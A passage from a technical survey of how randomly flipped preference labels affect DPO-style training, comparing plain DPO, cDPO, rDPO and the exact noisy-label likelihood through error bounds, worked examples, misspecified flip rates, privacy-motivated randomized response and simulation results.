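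The factor by which the correction enlarges the loss can also guide data purchases. Van Rooyen and Williamson rank sources of labels by price times the square of this factor. In the worst case the factor is 1/(1−2ρ), so labels with 20% flips are a better buy than clean ones only if they cost less than 36% as much.

### What the bounds leave out

The rDPO bound depends on β both directly and through γ. The largest margin equals β times the largest log-ratio gap the model can produce, and γ falls exponentially as that margin grows. If the largest gap is 20, the largest margin is 2 and γ is 0.105 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 the largest margin is 10 and γ is 0.000045. According to the bound, the second setting needs about 200,000 times as many pairs as the first.

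Much of that increase comes from holding the range of gaps fixed while β changes. A pair's clean margin is its reward difference for any β, so a larger β requires smaller gaps. Capping the margins instead would remove this dependence on β, but the bound would still grow exponentially with the largest reward difference. Zhou and colleagues' bound has a similar factor.

The bound is also too loose to predict the error in an actual run. Take 100,000 pairs, d = 4,096, a largest margin of 2 and ε = 0.2. Leaving out C and the δ term, the typical margin error can be as large as

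√(4,096/100,000) / (0.105 × 0.6) ≈ 3.2

when the margins themselves can't exceed 2. The bound is more useful for comparing flip rates than for deciding whether a dataset is large enough.

For neural networks, the bound in Theorem 4.2 has an extra term that doesn't depend on n. The term depends on how strongly the network's scores curve as its parameters change, and grows as the flip rate rises. For a log-linear model the curvature is zero and the term disappears, but for a network that trains all its layers, the bound stays above zero even with unlimited data.

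Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, which the theorem allows as long as d is much smaller than n. The model then learns about any one pair mostly from other pairs with similar features. If every pair had its own parameter, d would equal n and √(d/n) would stay at 1 however large the dataset grew. Large language models have far more parameters than preference datasets have pairs, so they can fit individual labels, including flipped ones.

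To avoid the term that doesn't vanish, Zhou and colleagues replace the logarithm in the loss with a squared error between probabilities. They write the label as +1 or −1, multiply it by 1/(1−2ρ) and compare it with 2σ(z) − 1, where z contains a modified log-ratio. This loss is bounded for any margin, whereas rDPO's can fall without limit. The resulting error bound shrinks like 1/((1−2ρ)√n) even for nonlinear models, provided the set of candidate models contains the ideal one. The paper's contribution is theoretical, so it doesn't settle whether language models train better with this loss.

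### cDPO's smaller variance and lasting bias

Chowdhury and colleagues prove no bound of this kind for cDPO, and no later paper appears to have published one, but the form it would take is clear. The difference between cDPO's estimate and the true preference is the sum of two parts. The first is the distance from the estimate to cDPO's own limit, which shrinks as n grows, as with any of these losses. The second is the distance from that limit to the true preference, which depends on p, ρ and ε but not on n.

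*To Smooth or Not?* (2021), a paper on classifiers, shows in Theorem 3.2 that training on smoothed noisy labels can be rewritten as training on clean labels plus two bias terms, both of which affect how confident the classifier becomes. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) studies logistic regression, the method on which DPO is based. Smoothing shrinks the log-odds, so the usual probability estimate stays wrong even with unlimited data. The paper also analyses a version that undoes the shrinkage, which uses data less efficiently than ordinary logistic regression when the model has the right form but is more robust when it has the wrong form. DPO has no separate step in which to undo the shrinkage, because the model generates its answers with the shrunken log-ratios.

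If an unknown process replaces a share α of the labels and the user doesn't correct for it, the error bound of Zhou and colleagues gains a term of order √α that no amount of data removes. Flipping labels at random with probability ρ is equivalent to replacing a share 2ρ of them with coin tosses, so uncorrected flips at a 5% rate give α = 0.1 and √α ≈ 0.32, multiplied by the other constants in the bound.

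A single pair is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose n judges label the same pair independently, with p = 0.9 and ρ = ε = 0.2. The chance that a recorded label favours A is 0.74. Let s be the share of the n labels that do. The three losses then estimate p as

- DPO: s
- cDPO: 0.2 + 0.6s
- rDPO: (s − 0.2)/0.6

The variance of s is 0.74 × 0.26/n = 0.192/n. cDPO multiplies this by 0.36 and rDPO divides it by 0.36. DPO's estimate is on average 0.16 too low and cDPO's is 0.256 too low, while rDPO's is right on average. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error:

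- DPO: 0.0256 + 0.192/n
- cDPO: 0.0655 + 0.069/n
- rDPO: 0.534/n

| Labels on the pair | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.218 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.005 |

cDPO has a smaller error than rDPO up to about 7 labels, and DPO has a smaller error than rDPO up to about 13. cDPO beats DPO only up to 3 labels.

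The rDPO formula can give impossible probabilities. With one label it gives either 1.33 or −0.33. A trained model can't output such values, so its margin grows without limit and its probability approaches 1 or 0. Replacing the impossible values with 1 and 0 lowers rDPO's error at ten labels from 0.053 to 0.034. With this change, rDPO becomes more accurate than cDPO at the fourth label and more accurate than DPO at the sixth.

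Those lower crossovers don't fully reflect the harm from margins that grow without limit, which barely affect an error measured in probabilities but still change what the model writes. With ten labels, rDPO has no finite best margin in about half of all datasets. The same is true of plain DPO in about 5% of datasets, when all ten labels agree, while cDPO always has a finite best margin.

The crossover also depends on how clear the preference is. For a pair with p = 0.6, flips lower DPO's estimate by only 0.04, and rDPO needs about 270 labels to overtake DPO and about 145 to overtake cDPO. On pairs close to a tie, there is little bias to remove, so the correction mostly adds variance.

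The factor 1/(1−2ε)² is exact only at p = 1/2 and otherwise understates how many more labels rDPO needs. In the example, where p = 0.9, clean labels would give the estimate a variance of 0.09/n, and rDPO needs 5.9 times as many labels to match it, not 2.8. At p = 0.99 it needs about 46 times as many. Clean labels on a clear-cut pair hardly vary, so flips add proportionally more noise.

The three losses always agree on which answer in a single pair is better, as they do with unlimited data, so the mean squared errors measure only how far off each loss's estimate of the preference strength is. When many pairs share parameters, the number of labels per parameter plays roughly the role of n.

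### Training that stops early

All the results so far concern the minimum of a loss, but developers usually stop training well before a model reaches it. Im and Li analyse training that stops early for plain DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that uses a hinge loss. In their main setting, only the last layer trains, and each prompt has one preferred and one rejected token. The prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferences. The model's vectors for the prompts lie on a sphere, clustered around one centre for each group, and k measures how tightly they cluster. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

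The theorem bounds the risk, the chance that the trained model orders a fresh clean pair wrongly. With d now the length of the vectors, and with centres far enough apart, the risk is at most a constant times

exp(−dk² / (5(2+k)))

provided that the flip rate stays below 1/2 by a gap of order ((2+k)/k)·√(log n/n). With d = 512, the exponential is about 0.00004 at k = 0.5 but 0.47 at k = 0.125, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Below the threshold, the flip rate doesn't appear in the bound, so for tightly clustered data a moderate number of flips should do little harm to the ordering even without a correction.

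Keeping the risk low at a given flip rate ρ requires a number of pairs that grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1−2ρ)²), ignoring logarithms. The rDPO bound has the same (1−2ρ) factor, although Im and Li study uncorrected losses and measure only whether the model orders pairs correctly.

The theorem's conditions are too strict for real datasets. They require the cosine of half the angle between the two centres to be below 1/5, which makes the tangent of that half-angle larger than 4.9. The tangent must also be at most √(log n), so n must exceed e^24, about 26 billion pairs. The theorem is therefore better read as an account of how clustering, flips and sample size interact.

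Im and Li's simulations support that account at ordinary data sizes. They trained a linear model on 512-dimensional data with between 200 and 2,000 examples and averaged 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of flip rates on tightly clustered data, but on loosely clustered data it fell sooner and approached a linear decline towards 50% at ρ = 0.5. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI's attitudes. Accuracy held up better under flips on the set whose two groups were further apart in the model's internal representations.

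Im and Li leave the comparison of noise-robust losses to future work, but their argument already covers part of it. The theorem requires only that a loss slope downwards at a margin of zero and have bounded curvature. Both cDPO and rDPO meet these conditions for any ε below 1/2, so the guarantee for plain DPO also applies to them. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so each loss gives all labels the same weight. The three losses therefore first move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size, which is equivalent to a change in learning rate. They can order pairs differently only once the margins have moved away from zero.

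## What happens when the assumed flip rate is wrong

The guarantees for rDPO hold when the user sets ε to the true flip rate ρ, but most users don't know ρ. If ε is too low, rDPO undoes only part of the shrinkage that flips cause, and the preferences it converges to lie between plain DPO's and the judges' real ones. If ε is too high, rDPO exaggerates the preferences, and on clear-cut pairs the margin can grow without limit. cDPO has no corresponding correct value of ε. When the dataset stores individual votes, every ε above zero moves the model further from the judges' preferences than plain DPO does.

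### The limits for any assumed rate

With unlimited labels, rDPO settles at σ(z) = (q−ε)/(1−2ε) and cDPO at σ(z) = ε + (1−2ε)q, whether or not ε equals ρ. Substituting q = ρ + (1−2ρ)p and subtracting 1/2 gives

- rDPO: σ(z) − 1/2 = [(1−2ρ)/(1−2ε)] (p − 1/2)
- cDPO: σ(z) − 1/2 = (1−2ε)(1−2ρ)(p − 1/2)

Flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1−2ρ. rDPO divides that distance by 1−2ε, which restores it only if the two rates match, while cDPO multiplies it by 1−2ε and shrinks it again. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, where q = 0.74 and the clean margin is 2.20, the limits are:

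| Assumed rate ε | rDPO probability | rDPO margin | cDPO probability | cDPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | none | none | 0.60 | 0.39 |

cDPO's bias on this pair grows in a straight line, from 0.16 at ε = 0 by 0.048 for every 0.1 added to ε. It can't exceed 0.4, the value at ε = 0.5, where the model ignores the labels altogether. The cost of a badly chosen ε is therefore limited and easy to predict. rDPO's probability climbs slowly at first and then quickly, and the step from ε = 0.2 to 0.25 moves the margin by more than the step from 0 to 0.2.

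The same arithmetic works on the loss itself. For a clean label with margin z, the average rDPO loss over the flips is

ℓ(z) + [(ρ−ε)/(1−2ε)] z

Plain DPO on data with flip rate ρ′ has the average loss ℓ(z) + ρ′z. When ε is too low, rDPO has the same average loss as plain DPO on cleaner data, with a flip rate of (ρ−ε)/(1−2ε). If 20% of labels flip and the user assumes 10%, the model learns what plain DPO would learn from data with 12.5% flips. When ε is too high, the coefficient of z becomes negative, and the average loss is the same as for rDPO on clean labels with an assumed rate of (ε−ρ)/(1−2ρ). Assuming 25% when the true rate is 20% has the same effect as assuming 8.3% when no labels have flipped. Both equivalences hold however the model computes its margins, so they apply to a language model as well as to a single pair.

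### When the optimum disappears

At ε = 0.3 the formula for rDPO asks for a probability of 1.1, which no margin can produce. As the margin becomes large, each further unit changes the average loss by

(1−q) − [ε/(1−2ε)] (2q−1)

For the pair above with ε = 0.3, the slope of the loss at large margins is 0.26 − 0.75 × 0.48 = −0.10. Each extra unit of margin then lowers the loss by about 0.10, so training never reaches a minimum. The slope becomes negative once ε exceeds the smaller of q and 1−q.

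The more the judges agree on a pair, the less ε can exceed ρ before the optimum disappears. For a pair with p above 1/2, the limit on ε is 1−q = ρ + (1−2ρ)(1−p), which exceeds ρ by (1−2ρ)(1−p). With ρ = 0.2, the limit is 0.44 for p = 0.6, 0.35 for p = 0.75, 0.26 for p = 0.9 and 0.206 for p = 0.99. Close to the limit, the optimal margin is far too large. For p = 0.99, setting ε to 0.205 instead of 0.2 raises the margin from 4.60 to 6.38. When the judges are unanimous, there is no finite optimum even with the correct ε.

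Sharing parameters across pairs can keep their margins finite. Suppose a model must give the same margin to a pair with p = 0.99 and a pair with p = 0.75. Their recorded shares average 0.722, so the common margin has a finite optimum for ε below 0.278, whereas the clearer pair alone would have one only for ε below 0.206. A model flexible enough to treat the clearer pair separately loses this protection.

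Exaggerated margins can also change the order of answers that the judges never compared. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 3 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. Judges compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, a fifth of the labels are flipped, and the user sets ε = 0.25. rDPO converges to a margin of 3.10 for B over C and for C over D, so B leads D by 6.20. The preference for A over D is strong enough that its margin has no finite optimum, so A's lead over D keeps growing and eventually passes B's lead. The model then wrongly ranks A above B. In the earlier example with four answers, uncorrected flips caused the opposite mistake.

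The exact noisy-label likelihood has the same optimal margin as rDPO for any assumed ε, so both lose their finite optimum at the same ε. Beyond that value, the likelihood's gradient with respect to the margin z shrinks like e^(−z), so the margin grows only logarithmically with training time, whereas under rDPO it grows linearly. In a run of ordinary length, overestimating the flip rate should therefore do less damage under the exact likelihood.

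### How wrong ε can be before plain DPO is better

Plain DPO misses p by 2ρ|p − 1/2|. rDPO with a positive ε below ρ always misses by less. With ε above ρ it overshoots, and it still does better than DPO as long as

(1−2ρ)/(1−2ε) − 1 < 2ρ

which rearranges to ε < 2ρ/(1+2ρ). The value of p cancels, so the same bound applies to every pair whose optimum is finite:

| True flip rate ρ | rDPO beats DPO for ε below | Largest tolerable overestimate |
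|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.444 | 11% |

On clean data, any positive ε makes rDPO worse than plain DPO. When few labels are flipped, rDPO can still beat plain DPO with an assumed rate nearly double the true one, although the margin for error is small in percentage points.

The bound makes rDPO look better than it is on clear pairs. At ρ = 0.2, any pair with p above 0.857 stops having a finite optimal margin before ε reaches 0.286. The fitted probability then tends to 1. For p = 0.9, that is an error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for DPO, so rDPO still has the smaller error on the probability scale even though its margin goes to infinity. In margin terms, DPO is 1.15 too low on this pair, and rDPO is more than 1.15 too high once ε passes about 0.24.

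With a limited number of labels, the best ε for rDPO is not even the true rate. Each of the three losses estimates p by taking the observed share of labels for A, measuring its distance from 1/2, and multiplying that distance by a constant. The constant is 1/(1−2ε) for rDPO, 1 for DPO and 1−2ε for cDPO. A larger constant removes more bias and adds more random variation. For the pair with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the setting that minimises the mean squared error, counting impossible probabilities at face value, is:

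| Labels on the pair | Best setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | cDPO with ε ≈ 0.31 |
| 3 | cDPO with ε ≈ 0.11 |
| 5 | plain DPO |
| 10 | rDPO with ε ≈ 0.10 |
| 30 | rDPO with ε ≈ 0.17 |
| 100 | rDPO with ε ≈ 0.19 |

With ten labels, rDPO has an error of 0.040 when ε is set to half the true flip rate ρ, compared with 0.053 when ε equals ρ and 0.045 for plain DPO. A user who tunes ε on a small dataset will therefore tend to find a value below ρ, so the tuned value isn't a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

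### Flip rates known by design

In one application the user does know ρ, because a procedure flips the labels on purpose to keep annotators' opinions private. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan use randomized response, a survey technique that Warner published in 1965, and protect only the label, since the prompts and answers are usually public. A number b, the privacy budget, sets the flip rate:

ρ = 1/(1 + e^b)

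Whoever sees the recorded label can then multiply their odds about the annotator's real opinion by at most e^b, which is 2.7 at b = 1. A smaller budget gives more privacy and more flips. By the upper bound for the corrected loss, the data requirement grows by 1/(1−2ρ)²:

| Privacy budget b | Flip rate ρ | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 4.7 |
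| 2 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.2 |

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan tested the corrected loss in simulations with n = 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons and privacy budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As the theory predicts, the estimation error fell as n grew but stayed higher than with ordinary estimation on the unflipped labels. They also analyse a weaker form of protection, in which a trusted party sees the real labels and adds random noise to the training objective once. This method flips no labels, so the loss needs no correction, and the extra error from privacy falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

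Later work confirms that flipping labels is a sensible way to protect them. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that randomized response attains the lower bound on error that applies to every mechanism with this local privacy guarantee. Later training preserves the guarantee as long as it never uses the raw labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) describes the flips as "controllable" noise, unlike adversarial corruption, which may also be present.

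Even here ε may be slightly wrong, because annotators also make mistakes. If 5% of labels flip by accident and a privacy budget of 1 then flips 26.9% of them on purpose, the combined rate is 29.2%. A user who sets ε = 0.269 corrects for exactly the deliberate flips and is left with plain DPO on data with 5% flips.

When the corruption is not a random flip, its effect depends on whether it happens before or after randomized response. Zhou and colleagues treat both cases, with a share α of labels coming from some bad distribution. With p = 0.9, a privacy budget of 1, α = 0.05 and bad labels that always favour B, corruption before randomized response makes the estimate of p too low by 0.045, because the correction recovers the corrupted preferences. Corruption afterwards makes the estimate too low by 0.074, because dividing by 1−2ε magnifies the corruption as well.

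### Choosing ε on held-out labels

When nobody has flipped the labels deliberately, the obvious approach is to train with several values of ε and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues do this, and also try rDPO on Anthropic's data, where the true flip rate is unknown. How well this approach works depends heavily on the held-out labels and the metric.

The ordinary DPO loss on held-out labels with the same flips is the wrong score for choosing ε. It is lowest when σ(z) = q, the share of noisy labels that favor the first response in the pair, and plain DPO reaches that minimum with plenty of data. Selecting ε by this loss would then always give ε = 0, however many labels had flipped.

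Scoring each candidate ε with its own rDPO loss fails in the other direction: if the model orders most pairs correctly, the largest candidate tends to look best. The average loss contains the term −[(ε−ρ)/(1−2ε)]z, which decreases as ε grows when z is positive, as it is for correctly ordered pairs. The values aren't comparable because each ε defines a different loss.

The flips distort preference accuracy less. If the model orders a share a of clean pairs correctly, it agrees with a share ρ + (1−2ρ)a of the noisy labels, so the candidate with the highest noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy. But on a single pair with unlimited labels, every ε orders the two responses the same way. Accuracy can detect differences that arise through shared parameters or limited data, but it doesn't measure the size of the margin, which is the main thing ε changes.

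Clean labels make ε much easier to choose. If the user can recover the original labels for some pairs, for instance from an audit that catches misclicks, the fraction that differ from the recorded labels is a direct estimate of ρ. With 400 such pairs and a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02. A second judge's labels can't replace the recovered ones, because two careful judges who each prefer A with probability 0.75 will disagree 37.5% of the time even without flips. Counting those disagreements as errors would make ε far too high.

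Some practitioners choose the flip rate by rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2. Any value in that range has a modest effect on cDPO, but the choice matters for rDPO. If the true rate is 0.05, rDPO does worse than plain DPO once the assumed rate exceeds 0.091, so a user who assumes 0.2 would be better off with plain DPO.

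### Why flips look like close preferences

Without clean labels, the user has to infer the flip rate from the noisy ones. Flips bring the recorded shares closer to an even split, and so does a general closeness of preferences, in which judges find all the answers more alike. To compare them, let 20% of labels flip in one dataset. In another, let no labels flip but make every reward difference 0.6 times as large. The last column shows how many labels on pairs of that kind are needed before the gap between the two shares reaches two standard errors:

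| Reward difference in the first dataset | Share for A with 20% flips | Share for A with rewards × 0.6, no flips | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.574 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.646 | about 19,000 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.769 | about 490 |
| 4 | 0.789 | 0.917 | about 41 |

For close pairs, the user can estimate only the product of 1−2ρ and the reward scale, where ρ is the flip rate, so label flips look the same as small reward differences. Clear pairs distinguish the two, because a flip rate of 0.2 limits the share of labels favoring the better response to 0.8, while a small reward scale sets no such limit. But the user has to identify the clear pairs from the same noisy labels.

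The inference also relies on the Bradley–Terry curve being exactly right. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2019) studies logistic regression with flipped labels. It notes that the logistic assumption alone makes unknown flip rates identifiable and that slight departures from it can change the estimates greatly, so it restricts its own analysis to known rates. Preference data could plausibly contain such a departure. If one judge in twenty sincerely prefers the answer everyone else rejects, the recorded share of votes for the popular answer on clear pairs will stop at about 95%, just as if 5% of labels had flipped.

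Looking at labels one by one doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues calculate the best possible test of whether a particular label has flipped, assuming the tester knows the true margin z and considers a flip as likely as not beforehand. The test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. It errs more at small margins because a flip on a close call looks like an ordinary minority vote.

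Researchers who estimate flip rates therefore add an assumption that determines the rate. *RoLNiP* (2023), which studies noisy labels for whether two examples belong to the same class, assumes that the data contain a "perfect" pair whose true label is certain. For preferences, this would be a pair with p = 1, whose recorded share is 1−ρ. If the clearest pair really has p = 0.95 and ρ is 0.2, its recorded share is 0.77 and the estimated flip rate is 0.23. When no pair is certain, this method always overestimates the flip rate, which is the dangerous direction for rDPO. The estimate is exactly the rate at which the clearest pair stops having a finite optimum.

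*CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate a separate pair of flip rates for each example. The estimates converge to the true rates, assuming that examples can be matched to similar clean ones, both with A preferred and with B preferred. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) treats a label as flipped if a cleanly trained model would give it a very low probability. This is reasonable for careless mistakes on easy pairs but gives little information about mistakes on close ones.

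*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside language modelling of how an estimated flip rate can be useful. Experts chose between pairs of crystals by looking at diagrams of their electron energies, and their votes disagreed with a standard numerical score 21% of the time. The researchers fitted a model that allows for reversed labels to 3,504 training labels and estimated that only about 5% were mistakes. They concluded that the experts had a criterion of their own. That estimate depends on the fitted model, so they had good reason to run a second test that doesn't need a flip rate. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, and in 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed with each other less than independent errors around the score would produce.

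### A simulation with tuned rates

Luo and colleagues ran a simulation in October 2026 that tested all of these losses with ε chosen from data. Each comparison had normally distributed features, and the true margin was a weighted sum of them. They generated clean labels from the Bradley–Terry model, reversed a share ρ at random, and measured how well each loss recovered the true weights. They varied the number of comparisons (2,000 or 8,000), the number of features (10 or 50) and the typical size of the margins (a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2.5), and repeated each combination 100 times.

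For every method they chose ε by the lowest log-loss on a random 20% of the comparisons with clean labels, from a grid of three to seven values. That is more help than most users would have. The relative error is the length of the difference between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights:

| Flip rate ρ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
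| 0 | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 0.3 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 0.4 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the error is 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for rDPO. cDPO is worse than DPO at every rate, as its limit predicts. rDPO improves on DPO only in the size of the weights. The average angle between the estimated and true weights is 0.383 radians, about 22 degrees, for both methods, so neither orders pairs better. Luo and colleagues explain this with an older result in statistics that flips shrink the fitted weights without changing their direction when the features are normally distributed and the flips don't depend on the features.

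On clean labels the ranking reverses. rDPO's error is 0.445, nearly three times DPO's 0.162 and slightly larger than rDPO's error with 30% flips. The paper doesn't print the grids of ε values, but rDPO with ε = 0 is plain DPO, so a grid that included zero should have brought rDPO's error much closer to DPO's. The smallest ε in the grid was probably positive, so rDPO corrected for flips that weren't there.

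When labels are clean and margins have a standard deviation of 2.5, rDPO with an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.05 converges to weights about 58% too large. Above roughly ε = 0.09 it has no finite optimum, and the estimate stays finite only because of the small penalty on large weights added to every method. A user who isn't sure whether a dataset has any flips should therefore include ε = 0 among the candidate values.

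The exact likelihood does slightly better than rDPO at every flip rate and considerably better on clean labels. Song and colleagues prove that, with known rates and a correct model, its estimates have a smaller variance than those of the corrected loss in large samples. They also prove that, with high probability, the likelihood has at most one stationary point, so its non-convexity is less of a concern. When ε is set too high, fitting clear pairs would require impossible probabilities. The exact likelihood gives these pairs little weight while rDPO gives them full weight, which probably explains its advantage on clean labels.

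Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, replaces the single flip rate with a reliability weight for each label. It leaves a label alone if the fitted model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. Its average error under random flips is 0.381, slightly below the exact likelihood's 0.385, but on clean labels its error is 0.178, close to DPO's.

Some patterns of flips can't be described by one rate. In one test, flips became more likely along a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had a skewed distribution. DPO's weights were off from the true direction by an average of 0.591 radians, and rDPO's by 0.592. rDPO still reduced the relative error from 0.666 to 0.556 by correcting the size of the weights. In another test, 5% or 10% of labels flipped, but only on clear-cut pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. Any single ε is then too low for the clear pairs and too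 high for the close ones. rDPO's angle error was 0.147, compared with 0.150 for DPO, 0.093 for the exact likelihood and 0.092 for RW-DPO.

Some robust methods instead require the user to set the share of labels to distrust, which can also be wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies methods that remove or down-weight suspicious pairs. The experiment used 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, with an attacker flipping 20% of the labels, and varied the assumed share from 0 to 32%. With an added regularisation term, the methods stayed closer to a model trained on clean labels than plain DPO did at every assumed share. This included zero, where the method removes nothing, so part of the benefit must come from the regularisation and not from knowing how many labels are wrong. Without that term, removing pairs generally made the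 result worse.

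## Evidence from classifiers trained on noisy labels

In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the exact noisy-label likelihood did slightly better than rDPO, and cDPO did worse than plain DPO. Researchers had compared the same losses years earlier on classifiers large enough to memorise individual labels. In those experiments, the exact likelihood also beat the unbiased correction, by a wider margin. But smoothing often beat uncorrected training, which one would not expect from its limit with unlimited data.

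### Backward and forward correction

A classifier with many classes needs more than one flip rate, because annotators may mistake a cat for a dog more often than for a truck. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, collect the rates in a noise matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. They use the matrix in two ways:

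- Backward correction computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies this list of losses by the inverse of T.
- Forward correction passes the network's predicted class probabilities through T, which turns them into predictions of the recorded labels, and then applies the ordinary loss.

With two classes and a single flip rate ε, the matrix and its inverse are

T = [1−ε, ε; ε, 1−ε]

T⁻¹ = [1−ε, −ε; −ε, 1−ε] / (1−2ε)

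Multiplying the losses ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) by the first row of the inverse of T gives the rDPO loss, [(1−ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1−2ε). Applying T to the probabilities σ(z) and σ(−z) gives (1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the negative logarithm of this is the exact negative log-likelihood of the noisy label. Patrini and colleagues prove that for any number of classes, not only the two in preference pairs, the backward loss averaged over the label noise equals the clean loss, while the forward loss has only the same minimizer as the clean loss.

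They tested both corrections by corrupting the training labels on purpose and measuring accuracy on clean test labels. The baseline was cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss of plain DPO. The datasets included IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, when the noise matrix was known:

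| Data and network | Flipped labels | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word embeddings | 10%, random | 84.6 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 10%, random | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 20%, random | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 60%, to a similar class | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 20%, random | 57.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
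| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 60%, to a similar class | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |

Both corrections helped a great deal under heavy noise. Under 20% random noise, backward correction did worse than no correction on both image datasets, while forward correction did better. Patrini and colleagues ran each image experiment on the deep networks only once, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. In the 32-layer network with 20% random flips, backward correction scored higher with an estimated matrix (86.9) than with the true one (83.0).

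They doubt that forward correction's advantage is statistical, since both corrections have the right optimum with unlimited data. They suggest that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble, or that the correction changes the shape of the loss, particularly its curvature. Neither explanation fits the 20% case well. With random flips spread over ten classes, the entries of the inverse are 1.26 and −0.03, which are unlikely to cause numerical trouble. And by their own theorem, backward correction leaves the curvature unchanged in ReLU networks. Unlike cross-entropy, the backward loss has no lower bound, and later work concentrated on that difference.

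### Smoothing with a negative rate

*To Smooth or Not?* puts smoothing and loss correction on a single scale. Ordinary label smoothing at rate r takes a share r of the weight off the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. For two classes the loss becomes

(1 − r/2)ℓ(z) + (r/2)ℓ(−z)

Nothing in this formula stops r from being negative, in which case the loss rewards the model for disagreeing with the other label. cDPO corresponds to r = 2ε. The paper shows that, when both classes have the same flip rate e, loss correction is smoothing at the rate

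r = 2e/(2e−1)

Half of this smoothing rate r is −e/(1−2e), the weight on the other label. The weight on the recorded label is 1 + e/(1−2e) = (1−e)/(1−2e). Both weights match the rDPO loss. Reversing a label adds z to the loss, so r/2 is also the coefficient of rDPO's linear term. At a flip rate of 0.2, cDPO uses r = 0.4 and rDPO uses r = −0.67. The paper states the same equivalence for forward correction, but in that case the two losses share only the location of their minimum, because no weighted sum of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) equals the forward loss.

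Some smoothing may help even on clean labels. If r* is the best rate on clean data, the best rate on noisy data is

(r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

which turns negative once e exceeds r*/2. A dataset on which r* = 0.4 works best should therefore favour positive smoothing up to a flip rate of 0.2. If r* = 0, any flips at all call for a negative rate.

The clearest test uses AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, where plain training worked best on clean labels. The matched rate comes from the four-class version of the formula. Accuracies are again in percent:

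| Flip rate | Smoothing, r = 0.2 | Plain | Negative rate matched to the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.79 | 88.20 | 88.20 |
| 0.1 | 86.99 | 87.79 | 88.00 |
| 0.2 | 85.67 | 86.80 | 87.75 |
| 0.3 | 83.47 | 85.24 | 87.21 |
| 0.4 | 81.04 | 82.39 | 86.43 |

The negative smoothing rate matched to the noise level kept accuracy within two points of clean training even with 40% of labels wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, overcorrecting with the rate suited to 20% flips gave 84.47% accuracy, well below plain training.

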